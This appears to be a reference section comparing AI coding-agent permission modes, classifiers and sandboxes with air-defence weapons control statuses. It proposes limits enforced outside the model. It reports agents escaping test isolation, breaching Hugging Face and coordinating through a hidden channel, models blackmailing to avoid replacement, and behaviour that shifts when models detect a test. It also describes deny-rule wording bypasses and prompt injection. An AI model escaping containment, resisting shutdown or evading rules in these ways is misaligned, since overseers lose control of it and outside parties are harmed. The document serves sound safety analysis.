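When an AI agent is working, the question of which actions need a person's approval can come up many times an hour, and developers answer it mostly through settings in their products. Two well-documented examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming agents. The user states a goal, and a model works towards it by reading and editing files and running commands, often on the user's own computer. A wrong command could delete files or publish a password.

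Anthropic and OpenAI both revise these settings often. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic documented six permission modes for Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood on 26 May 2026, describes the equivalent settings for Codex, but OpenAI has since changed some of them.

### Four ways to approve an action

| Who approves | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for most actions | Manual mode | The "untrusted" approval policy |
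| The user, once for a whole class of actions | The acceptEdits mode, or an allow rule | The default, which lets the agent work freely inside the project folder |
| A second model | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Nobody | The bypassPermissions mode | Full access |

In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The acceptEdits mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder and run seven common file commands there, including those that copy, move and delete. Two more modes don't fit the table. In plan mode, the agent can read and propose changes but can't edit until the user approves its plan. The dontAsk mode blocks everything that would otherwise need a prompt, which suits automated jobs with nobody to answer.

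Auto mode sends actions to a second model, the classifier, for approval instead of asking the user. Anthropic made it the starting mode on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and later for terminal sessions on every plan. In this report's terms, Manual mode keeps the user in the loop, while Auto mode puts the user on the loop because an action the classifier approves goes ahead unless the user interrupts.

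Codex controls permissions with two settings. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, the agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, has no network access, and needs approval to go beyond either limit.

Before April 2026, Codex users mainly chose between the default, which prompted them often, and full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a third option, Auto-review, in which a separate agent answers the requests that would have gone to the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, only the reviewer changes and the sandbox stays the same. Actions inside the sandbox get no review.

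### One action, from proposal to execution

Suppose a user in auto mode asks Claude Code to fix a bug and share the result. The agent fixes the bug and then proposes a force push, a command that overwrites the history of the team's shared copy of the code.

1. The model writes a request that names a tool and a command. At this stage it is only text. Claude Code, an ordinary program, decides whether to run it.
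2. The program compares the command with the rules that the user or the organisation has written. It checks the rules that deny first, then those that require a prompt, then those that allow. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.
3. If no rule matches, the program lets read-only actions and edits in the project folder go ahead. A force push is neither.
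4. The command goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and most of the agent's earlier actions. Its instructions are to block force pushes by default. A message such as "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because the user has to name the branch as well.
5. If the classifier approves, the command runs. If it blocks, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. If the classifier returns no verdict, the command doesn't run.

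The same two actions fare differently in each mode when nobody has written any rules:

| Mode | Edit an ordinary project file | Force push |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| acceptEdits | Runs | Asks the user |
| plan | Waits until the user approves a plan | Goes to the classifier, or to the user if auto mode is unavailable |
| auto | Runs | Goes to the classifier, which blocks it by default |
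| dontAsk | Refused | Refused |
| bypassPermissions | Runs | Runs |

A few actions, such as deleting the user's whole home directory, need approval even in the last mode. In a terminal, the prompt blocks the action if nobody answers within two minutes, so an unattended agent can't carry it out. Users can switch off this prompt too.

### Allow-lists, deny-lists and sandboxes

An allow-list names the actions an agent may take without approval, and a deny-list names those it may not take. Most agents use both, with a person or a second model deciding on any action neither list covers.

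Lists of commands are hard to write because the program matches text, and the same action can be worded in many ways. Anthropic's documentation of permission rules, as of 25 November 2026, gives the example of a rule that denies commands beginning "git push" but doesn't stop "git -C . push", which does the same thing. The company warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

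Allow rules tend to fail by being too broad. A rule that permits any command beginning with "python" permits anything a Python program can do, which is nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement dated 7 August, reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for commands by June, that 5% allowed every command outright, and that another 43% had rules like the "python" one. Auto mode ignores these very broad rules while it is on.

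Users can also give an agent standing authority without opening a settings file. When the agent asks for permission in Manual mode, the prompt often includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again" for that type of command. For a shell command, choosing this option saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same project. A rule can specify a tool and a pattern, but not an expiry date or a reason.

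A sandbox instead uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is worded. With the network off, "git -C . push" to a remote server fails just as "git push" does. But a sandbox doesn't check whether an action is sensible, and a sandboxed command can still delete the whole project folder. Codex therefore makes the folder's version history read-only, so an agent that ruins the current files can't also destroy the earlier versions. OpenAI's cloud service makes passwords and keys available while the environment is being set up, then removes them before the agent starts.

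OpenAI also limits network access for its own staff's agents. The internal policy it describes allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, with Auto-review switched on and full access unavailable.

### Limits that depend on a model

The limits differ in what has to work for them to hold.

| Limit | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
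| Sandbox | The operating system or a container | Someone gives it too much room, or the harm happens inside it |
| Deny, ask and allow rules | The agent program | The command has the same effect but different wording |
| Classifier or Auto-review | A second model | The second model misjudges the action |
| "Don't push until I've looked" in the conversation, in auto mode | The second model, which rereads the conversation at each check | The program shortens a long conversation and drops the message |
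| Standing instructions in a project file | Mainly the agent's own model | The model doesn't follow them |

Only the first two rows hold regardless of a model's judgement. According to Anthropic's documentation, the instructions in the last row influence what the agent tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Someone who needs certainty that the agent won't push should write a deny rule, preferably with a sandbox that blocks the network.

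Like a person approving a computer's shot, the second model helps only if it makes different errors from the first, and Anthropic tries to achieve this by withholding information from it. An agent can read a web page containing hidden instructions and follow them, an attack called prompt injection. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier leave out the content of files and web pages, so the hidden text can't reach it directly. As a result, the classifier may lack information that would make an action obviously wrong, such as that a file is the only copy of someone's work. Claude Code partly makes up for this by checking for unsaved changes before a command that would discard them and showing the classifier the result.

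Some limits depend on tool authors labelling their tools honestly. Codex always requires approval for an outside tool's action if the tool's author has labelled it destructive, but this rule doesn't cover destructive actions that the author hasn't labelled.

An agent that can edit its own settings could widen its own authority. Codex keeps its settings folder in the project read-only. Claude Code gives its settings files special protection, and it does not let a project's settings file start a session in auto or bypassPermissions mode. Otherwise, a programmer could download a stranger's project and unknowingly accept the stranger's choice of permissions.

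### How users behave over time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so these users had changed the setting themselves.

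Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The interruptions suggest that at least some of these users are paying attention. But most interruptions were about the work itself, so the rate doesn't show how often users would catch a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%).

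The figures compare newer users with more experienced ones, and the two groups may differ in more than experience. Everyone in the sample had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Some of these heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

Anthropic also had a model rate 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). These are the model's estimates from limited context, and Anthropic can't see what checks its customers apply afterwards.

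### Do people read what they approve?

According to the August announcement, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't show that they approve without reading, because if only one prompt in 1,000 deserved a refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they examine a plan for a whole task more closely than a single command. They may also reject more plans because plans are more often a matter of taste.

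Anthropic tested attention directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. The last row of the table is derived from Anthropic's count of cases in which only the tester or only the classifier blocked the command.

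| Who checks the command | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 (13.6%) | 910 |
| The classifier | 937 (89.0%) | 116 |
| Both, with either able to block | 943 (89.6%) | 110 |

Adding the tester to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. If people's errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Those commands seem to have been harder for people too.

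Testers also became less attentive over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hawley described the same weakness in Patriot operators. Nearly every event was harmless in both cases, although the operators had too little to do and the testers had too many prompts.

The study has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and people guarding their own files might do better. The experiment measures missed dangers but not false alarms. Anthropic also published it to support a change to its own product. The main comparison is fair for the decision Anthropic was making, since the alternative to auto mode was ordinary users clicking through prompts. It doesn't show that a classifier outperforms an attentive expert who sees a few important requests a day, and Anthropic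 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Frequent prompts also drive people to turn off checks altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. A stricter default can therefore reduce overall oversight if it annoys enough users into bypassing every check.

Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the modes, and a model graded the harm.

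Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no extra checks, so auto mode had few successful attacks to prevent. The second reviewer made a larger difference in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

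People reviewing finished work show a milder version of the same drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

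Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to approving, though they do not claim to have proved this. The agents were updated during the period and may have written better code, which would explain both more approvals and fewer comments. Even the later approval rate is far below the 97% for permission prompts. Pull request reviewers see a complete piece of work and can spend hours on it, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work.

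### Scales of autonomy and records of delegation

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues propose a scale based on what the user does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to sort agents by risk.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user directs every action and the agent carries it out |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any point |
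| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs approval |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can watch and use an emergency off switch |

The levels don't correspond exactly to permission modes. In Manual mode the agent chooses the steps and the user approves them, so the user is arguably an approver at L4, whether prompts come every minute or once a week. For this level, Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals", and the experiment with planted commands suggests how serious that problem is. For L5, they ask what should happen after someone uses the off switch.

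Other writers separate how independently an agent acts from what it may do, much as air defence separates the engagement mode from the weapons control status. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines five levels of autonomy, from A0, where the agent may only observe, to A4. At A2 the agent needs approval before each action with real consequences, while at A3 it acts alone within set bounds. For example, an agent at A2 and one at A3 might both be allowed to make payments of up to $100, but only the first would need approval for each payment. An agent at A4 can also pass limited authority to other agents.

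Claude Code's agents can delegate parts of a task to subagents, which creates a risk that a subagent will have more authority than its parent. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, checks the subagent's actions by the same rules as the parent's, and reviews the finished work. Claude Code ignores any looser permission mode specified in the subagent's definition.

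Such checks work inside one product. When an agent deals with an outside service, such as a bank, the service also needs to know who sent it and with what limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a way to do this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons on websites. One digital credential identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what authority the user has delegated to the agent. The service can check all three before it acts, and an investigator can later trace an action back to the person who authorized the agent, but can't tell from the record whether that person had thought about the decision.

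### What armed forces say about their own agents

Armed forces have published little about what their own AI agents may do without approval. As of 2026, none appears to have published a list of permitted and forbidden actions comparable to the software makers' documentation or to the US Army's definitions of the weapons control statuses. The US directive on autonomous weapons wouldn't normally cover an agent that drafts orders, searches intelligence reports or maintains software.

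Armed forces may have detailed rules that they keep secret, as the US Navy does with its doctrine statements. Those that use commercial agents could also set limits without writing doctrine, because administrators can turn off auto mode and bypassPermissions mode for a whole organisation.

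## Which parts of the practice carry over to AI agents

Armed forces have published few rules for their own AI agents, but several writers have proposed governing autonomous weapons and military AI with settings that commanders choose beforehand.

### Comparisons already in print

*Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in The American Mind, makes the closest comparison with air defence. It proposes putting autonomous weapons under weapons hold, tight and free. A named commander would set the status, and the loosest status available would depend on how hard it is to tell targets from civilians in that place. The essay would allow tight or free against warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, but in central Tehran it would require hold, with a person authorizing each engagement. It argues that a status makes responsibility clear because the status is "a decision with a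 name and an owner".

The essay assumes that a weapons control status works the same way for a machine as for a crew, but only the crew can decline a shot that the status permits.

Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, proposes a different arrangement in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A mechanism outside the AI system would check whether the system may take an action. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait for a fixed period and abort if no authorization arrived. The amount of human approval required would depend on what the action could damage, rather than on a single setting for the whole system.

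Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, also want people to make their choices early. They argue that by the time an AI asks someone to approve a strike, its earlier decisions about positions and priorities have already narrowed the options. They would build the commander's intent into the software instead.

Others would vary a system's authority by function. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, would give systems more freedom to sort intelligence than to designate targets, which would need a person's approval. *Agentic Warfare*, from Scale AI, a company that sells AI, calls for separate rules for agents that advise, recommend or orchestrate. In *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (Modern War Journal, 2026), Captain Christine Hogsteyn applies level L2 of the scale by Feng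 and colleagues to artillery. The agent would process targets through several steps, then present the result to a person, who could approve or edit it.

The rest of this section is this reference's own analysis, except where it names a source. Setting authority in advance works in air defence when six conditions hold:

1. People can list the actions the system might take.
2. The system can measure what triggers them.
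3. The system does only what the rule says.
4. The crew can test the setting with its effect switched off.
5. The person who chooses the setting understands it and answers for it.
6. That person can withdraw it before it does harm.

### Listing the actions

An Aegis doctrine statement specifies one of a few responses, such as preparing an engagement or firing, and the C-RAM gun can only fire or hold fire. An agent with a command line can combine ordinary commands in far more ways than anyone could review. Fifty permitted commands allow 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, different ten-step sequences.

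Oktenli points out that approving each command separately misses harm that comes from the sequence. Suppose an agent is allowed to read the customer database, write files to a shared folder and publish that folder on the company's website. Each action may be routine, but together they can leak every customer's address.

An agent can prepare a leak in countless ways, but it has to send the data somewhere, so it is easier to list the few actions that can cause harm outside its workspace. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a software vendor's article about guidance from the US National Security Agency, gives examples of actions that need human approval, including resetting systems, sending data out of the network, and deleting critical records or logs. The NSA was one of six national cybersecurity agencies that published joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026, according to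 Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies' Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*.

### Measuring the triggers

Air defence rules test properties such as speed, altitude and distance. Settings for agents can test comparable properties, including a file's location, a network address, the size of a payment and the time. An ordinary program can enforce a rule such as "payments under $100", but a person or a model has to judge each case under a rule such as "reasonable payments".

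Even a measurable limit can be inadequate if it covers only single actions. An agent that may pay up to $100 without approval could make fifty payments of $99. The rule also needs to limit the total, just as the air defence commander needs to know how many interceptors a battery may use.

Many of the questions that matter most to an agent's user can't be answered by measurement. A program can check that an email came from a supplier's address, but not whether the supplier really wants to change its bank details. Air defence systems likewise can't directly measure a track's identity. The agent that judges a request to be genuine therefore shouldn't be the only check on the payment.

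### Doing only what the rule says

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, contrasts Aegis and Patriot with weapons that use trained models. The older systems follow if-then rules, so engineers can trace why an input led to a response. A trained model learns its rules from data, and its behaviour can change without warning when conditions differ from those in training. The group cites Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images. Its early training data came from the Middle East, and it was of little use in Ukraine until new images of that terrain became available.

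When Patriot's computer misclassified the British Tornado as a missile, it was still following its rules. An AI agent can also fail by pursuing its goal in a way that nobody authorized.

OpenAI had a serious case of this in July 2026, while internally testing several models' cybersecurity skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model. CyberScoop reported that the company called the breach a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as much as of security.

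The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents cooperated through a hidden message board. OpenAI also says that the models communicated through unauthorized channels and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

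These events can't show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company's production guardrails would have detected the July behaviour as unsafe, though this is OpenAI's own assessment after the event. But the events do rule out relying on an agent's instructions alone, and they support Oktenli's case for enforcing limits outside the model.

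External limits also have to be stronger for an agent than for a missile. An interceptor can't turn the key in an Aegis ship's Fire Inhibit Switch, but OpenAI's agents found and exploited flaws in the infrastructure that was supposed to contain them. Engineers therefore have to design an agent's limits as they would defences against an intruder, and assume that the agent may try every route they leave open.

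### Testing with the effect switched off

Testing Aegis doctrine against real traffic with the weapons switched off is useful because the switch prevents launches and the computer applies the same rules whether or not a missile can launch. With an AI agent, the switch might not block every action, and the agent might behave differently when its actions are blocked.

The July incident shows the first problem. The models were in a test that was meant to have no outside effects, but the test itself caused the damage.

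The second is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic researchers found signs of this in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which put models in a fictional company where they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the gap alone doesn't prove that recognising the test changed the behaviour.

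*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) provides better causal evidence. The researchers altered models' written reasoning to add or remove the idea that the models were being tested, and the models took fewer covert actions when the idea was present. Both studies used models from 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

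Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* warns that an agent could learn to deceive its evaluators. Tests can mislead without anything so deliberate. If a model recognises a test with probability r and then behaves perfectly, but otherwise takes a forbidden action at rate m, testers will see a rate of

(1 − r) × m.

With r at 80% and m at one in 1,000, testers will see one forbidden action in 5,000 tests on average. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit for this model is about 0.3% / 0.2 = 1.5%, or one in 67, compared with the 0.3% given earlier for an Aegis statement. Testers usually don't know r, so they can't make this correction.

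The nearest equivalent to the Aegis procedure is to run the agent on real work while a separate program records its proposed actions and carries out none of them. The agent then has less evidence that it is in a test. The method works well for single actions, such as approving a refund, but less well for long tasks, where each step depends on the result of the one before. If the program never runs the first command, the testers can't see what the agent would have done with its output. A missile launch is the last step of an engagement, so a ship's crew can block it and still observe every step before it.

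### Understanding the setting and answering for it

An Aegis captain approves a few statements after months of review and testing. The limits on a software agent come from several people. The developer trains the model, a product team chooses the defaults, an administrator may restrict them, and the user adds rules while working on something else. Each may assume that another has checked the combination.

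The people who set an agent's limits can't fully predict what the model will do, but they can understand the limits, which are often simpler than an Aegis doctrine statement. Someone who blocks all network access, for example, doesn't need to know what the agent might have sent. This is a reason to use a few broad limits that hold whatever the model does, rather than a long list of exceptions based on how it is expected to behave.

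The product also has to make the limits visible. The Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon's interface to show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will. It also requires feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An agent's interface could meet the same standard by showing in one place what the agent may do without asking, who allowed it and when the permission ends.

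A named person also has to answer for the result. This idea, from The American Mind, carries over easily because an organisation can require a name and a reason for every loosened setting. That person should have time to think about the decision. Under the NSA guidance, as the vendor's article describes it, designers and operators, not the agent, decide where human approval is required.

### Withdrawing authority in time

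A ship's crew may have half a minute to abort a missile in flight, but an agent's command can finish in a fraction of a second, before anyone has read it. Still, people can delay or reverse many of an agent's actions. An email program can keep messages in a queue for ten minutes, which gives people time to cancel them, as a missile's flight does for the crew. A bank can hold a payment until the next morning.

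Most agent work can wait for human approval, although speed matters in some tasks, such as defending a computer network. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. It cites research suggesting that people can't grasp a situation in under about three seconds and gain little from having more than seven. An air defence crew may not have that long, whereas an agent's user usually does but gets too many requests to consider each one carefully. Agents should therefore ask about fewer actions and allow more time for each.

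Withdrawal also depends on someone noticing the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and found they had already been revoked. Like the watch on the USS Gettysburg, people at OpenAI had controls but didn't use them in time because they didn't know what was happening.

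A limit on the number of actions works even when nobody has noticed a mistake. If an agent wrongly sends 30 emails a minute and a person notices after 20 minutes, it will have sent 600 emails, compared with 25 if it had been limited to 25 an hour.

The rules for restoring authority matter as well. In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes that a weapon should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Its permission to fire would end as soon as it lost the evidence behind that permission, such as a reliable position or target track. The permission would return only after the evidence had stayed good for some time, independent confirmation or a new decision by an operator. Otherwise, an enemy could jam the weapon in bursts and restore its full permissions in each gap.

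Oktenli anticipates the objection that an enemy could then disarm the weapon by jamming it continuously. He proposes removing only the permissions that depend on the lost evidence, so the weapon might still navigate, observe and report. This also suits agents, which could lose permission to change anything when they can't reach their approver but continue to read, analyse and raise alarms.

### The case for letting the agent judge

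The points above treat the agent as a source of errors, but an agent can also recognise when a rule doesn't fit the case, which a doctrine statement can't do. In the earlier example of the friendly jet with a dead transponder, an agent that could read the flight schedule might have seen that a jet was due back and then asked the controller or declined to fire.

Some military writers think detailed permissions waste this ability. An article in War on the Rocks about uncrewed aircraft that will fly with crewed fighters argues that operators should expect surprises from an agent and judge each on its merits, rather than assume a malfunction. Another War on the Rocks article describes a group of agents that its writer runs at home on military lines, with central planning, decentralized execution and a clear statement of the commander's intent. It recommends that the Department of Defense treat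 agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions and have people own the risk.

Hurley (2026), in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, instead concludes from the same military tradition that planners should keep some decisions for themselves. He writes that commanders can give people broad orders because people interpret intent, carry out implied tasks and adapt when the plan changes, whereas AI-enabled weapons lack ethical reasoning and may miss context. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might supply sensor data to help identify a contact, while only people declare the contact hostile and give clearance to fire.

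Hurley's claim about context may prove too strong as models improve, but attackers can also exploit a model's judgement, and better judgement may not remove that risk. Oktenli describes an intrusion disclosed in November 2025 in which attackers persuaded a model that it was in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of the attack on about thirty organisations. If it had been free to set aside rules that seemed wrong in context, the attackers would only have had to supply a false context.

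The agent's judgement can still be useful if it can only narrow what the rules allow. Let P be the set of actions that the rules permit and J the set that the agent judges sensible. The system carries out only the actions in both sets,

P ∩ J.

The agent can decline a permitted action, as a crew can under weapons free, but it can't carry out one outside P. If it thinks the rules are too strict, it can ask a person to change them. This rules out the initiative a good subordinate shows when an order no longer makes sense and nobody is available to change it. That loss is acceptable when waiting does little harm, but harder to accept during an attack.

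Declining to act on an alarm can also do harm, because an attacker may persuade an agent to ignore a real intrusion. The agent should therefore report every such decision to a person.

### An invented network-defence agent

In this invented example, a company has 400 computers and an agent that watches them for intruders. The agent's only defensive action is to disconnect a computer from the network. To do this, it must send a request to a separate program, the gateway, which holds the only password for disconnecting computers and checks each request against the current order.

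| Part of the order | What it states |
|---|---|
| Hold | The agent reports what it sees. The gateway disconnects a computer only when the approver says so. |
| Tight | The agent may disconnect a computer that is running a program on a list of known malware. |
| Free | The agent may disconnect any computer that behaves abnormally, unless it is on a list of protected machines. |
| Assets | Only office computers and ordinary servers. The login server and the telephone system are off limits under every status. |
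| Time | Free lasts until midnight and then becomes tight. |
| Number | At most five disconnections in any hour without approval. |
| Approver | The security manager on duty, whom the order names. |
| Cut-off | A switch on the gateway that only the approver can operate. |

For agents, as in air defence, weapons tight is an allow-list and weapons free is a deny-list. But the agent's version of weapons hold leaves out self-defence, which the military version always permits. Soldiers may protect themselves because their lives are at stake, but an agent allowed to protect its own operation could treat an attempt to switch it off as an attack.

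At 21:00 the manager hears that criminals are attacking similar companies with new ransomware, so she changes the status from tight to free.

At 22:40, ransomware too new to be on the malware list infects a computer in the accounts department. The number of infected computers doubles every five minutes, and the manager needs 20 minutes to respond to an alarm. Under the "free" status, the agent disconnects the first computer within a minute, before the infection spreads. Under "hold" or "tight", it could only raise the alarm, and 16 computers would be infected by the time the manager responded at 23:00.

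The second incident involves a friendly system. That afternoon, contractors moved the company's backups to a new server, but nobody added it to the protected list, which still includes the old one. At 23:15 the new server begins its first backup and writes thousands of encrypted files. This looks like ransomware, so the agent disconnects the server. Forty computers that were sending it data now try to reconnect many times a second. The agent treats this as abnormal too and disconnects three of them, including the one that takes customers' orders.

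Counting the computer in accounts, the agent has now disconnected five machines in an hour. At 23:17 the gateway blocks a sixth disconnection and phones the manager. She turns the switch at 23:25, puts the agent on hold and reconnects the four healthy machines.

| | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers that the ransomware infects | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Healthy machines that the agent disconnects | 0 | 0 | 4 |
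| Healthy machines it might have disconnected with no limit on number | 0 | 0 | 41 |

The new server was like a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder. It was harmless, but nothing marked it as friendly. Two weeks of testing with the gateway switched off might have shown that ordinary backups look like ransomware, but it would not have included a server that arrived that afternoon.

The manager's choice was still reasonable because she could undo the mistakes. The earlier formula for firing on an unknown track gives a threshold of C / (C + L), where C is the harm from acting against a friend and L the harm from letting an attacker through. Suppose the company would lose 300 hours of work if the ransomware spread to 15 more computers, and 2 hours if the agent wrongly disconnected a machine for a few minutes. Disconnecting is then worthwhile if the chance of infection is above 2/302, or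 about 0.7%. If the agent wiped the machine instead, a mistake that destroyed the new backups might lose 5,000 hours, and the threshold would be 5,000/5,300, or about 94%. A missile crew can't undo shooting down an airliner, so a deny-list is easier to defend for an agent whose actions are reversible than for a battery.

The agent might have done better by using its judgement. If it had found the contractors' notice about the move, it could have left the server connected and phoned the manager. An intruder could forge such a notice, so phoning the manager matters as much as leaving the server connected.

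All of these limits depend on the gateway being the agent's only way to disconnect a computer. If an administrator had left another password where the agent could read it, the agent could bypass the status, the numerical limit and the switch. So the company should also have a monitor that compares the gateway's record with what is happening on the network and alerts the manager to any disconnection the gateway didn't make.

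After the incident, the manager follows Oktenli's rule for restoring permission. She keeps the agent on hold overnight, even though someone must stay awake to answer its alarms. In the morning, her team adds the new server to the protected list and checks the list against every machine on the network. She then returns the agent to tight. Setting it to free would require a new order with its own end time.
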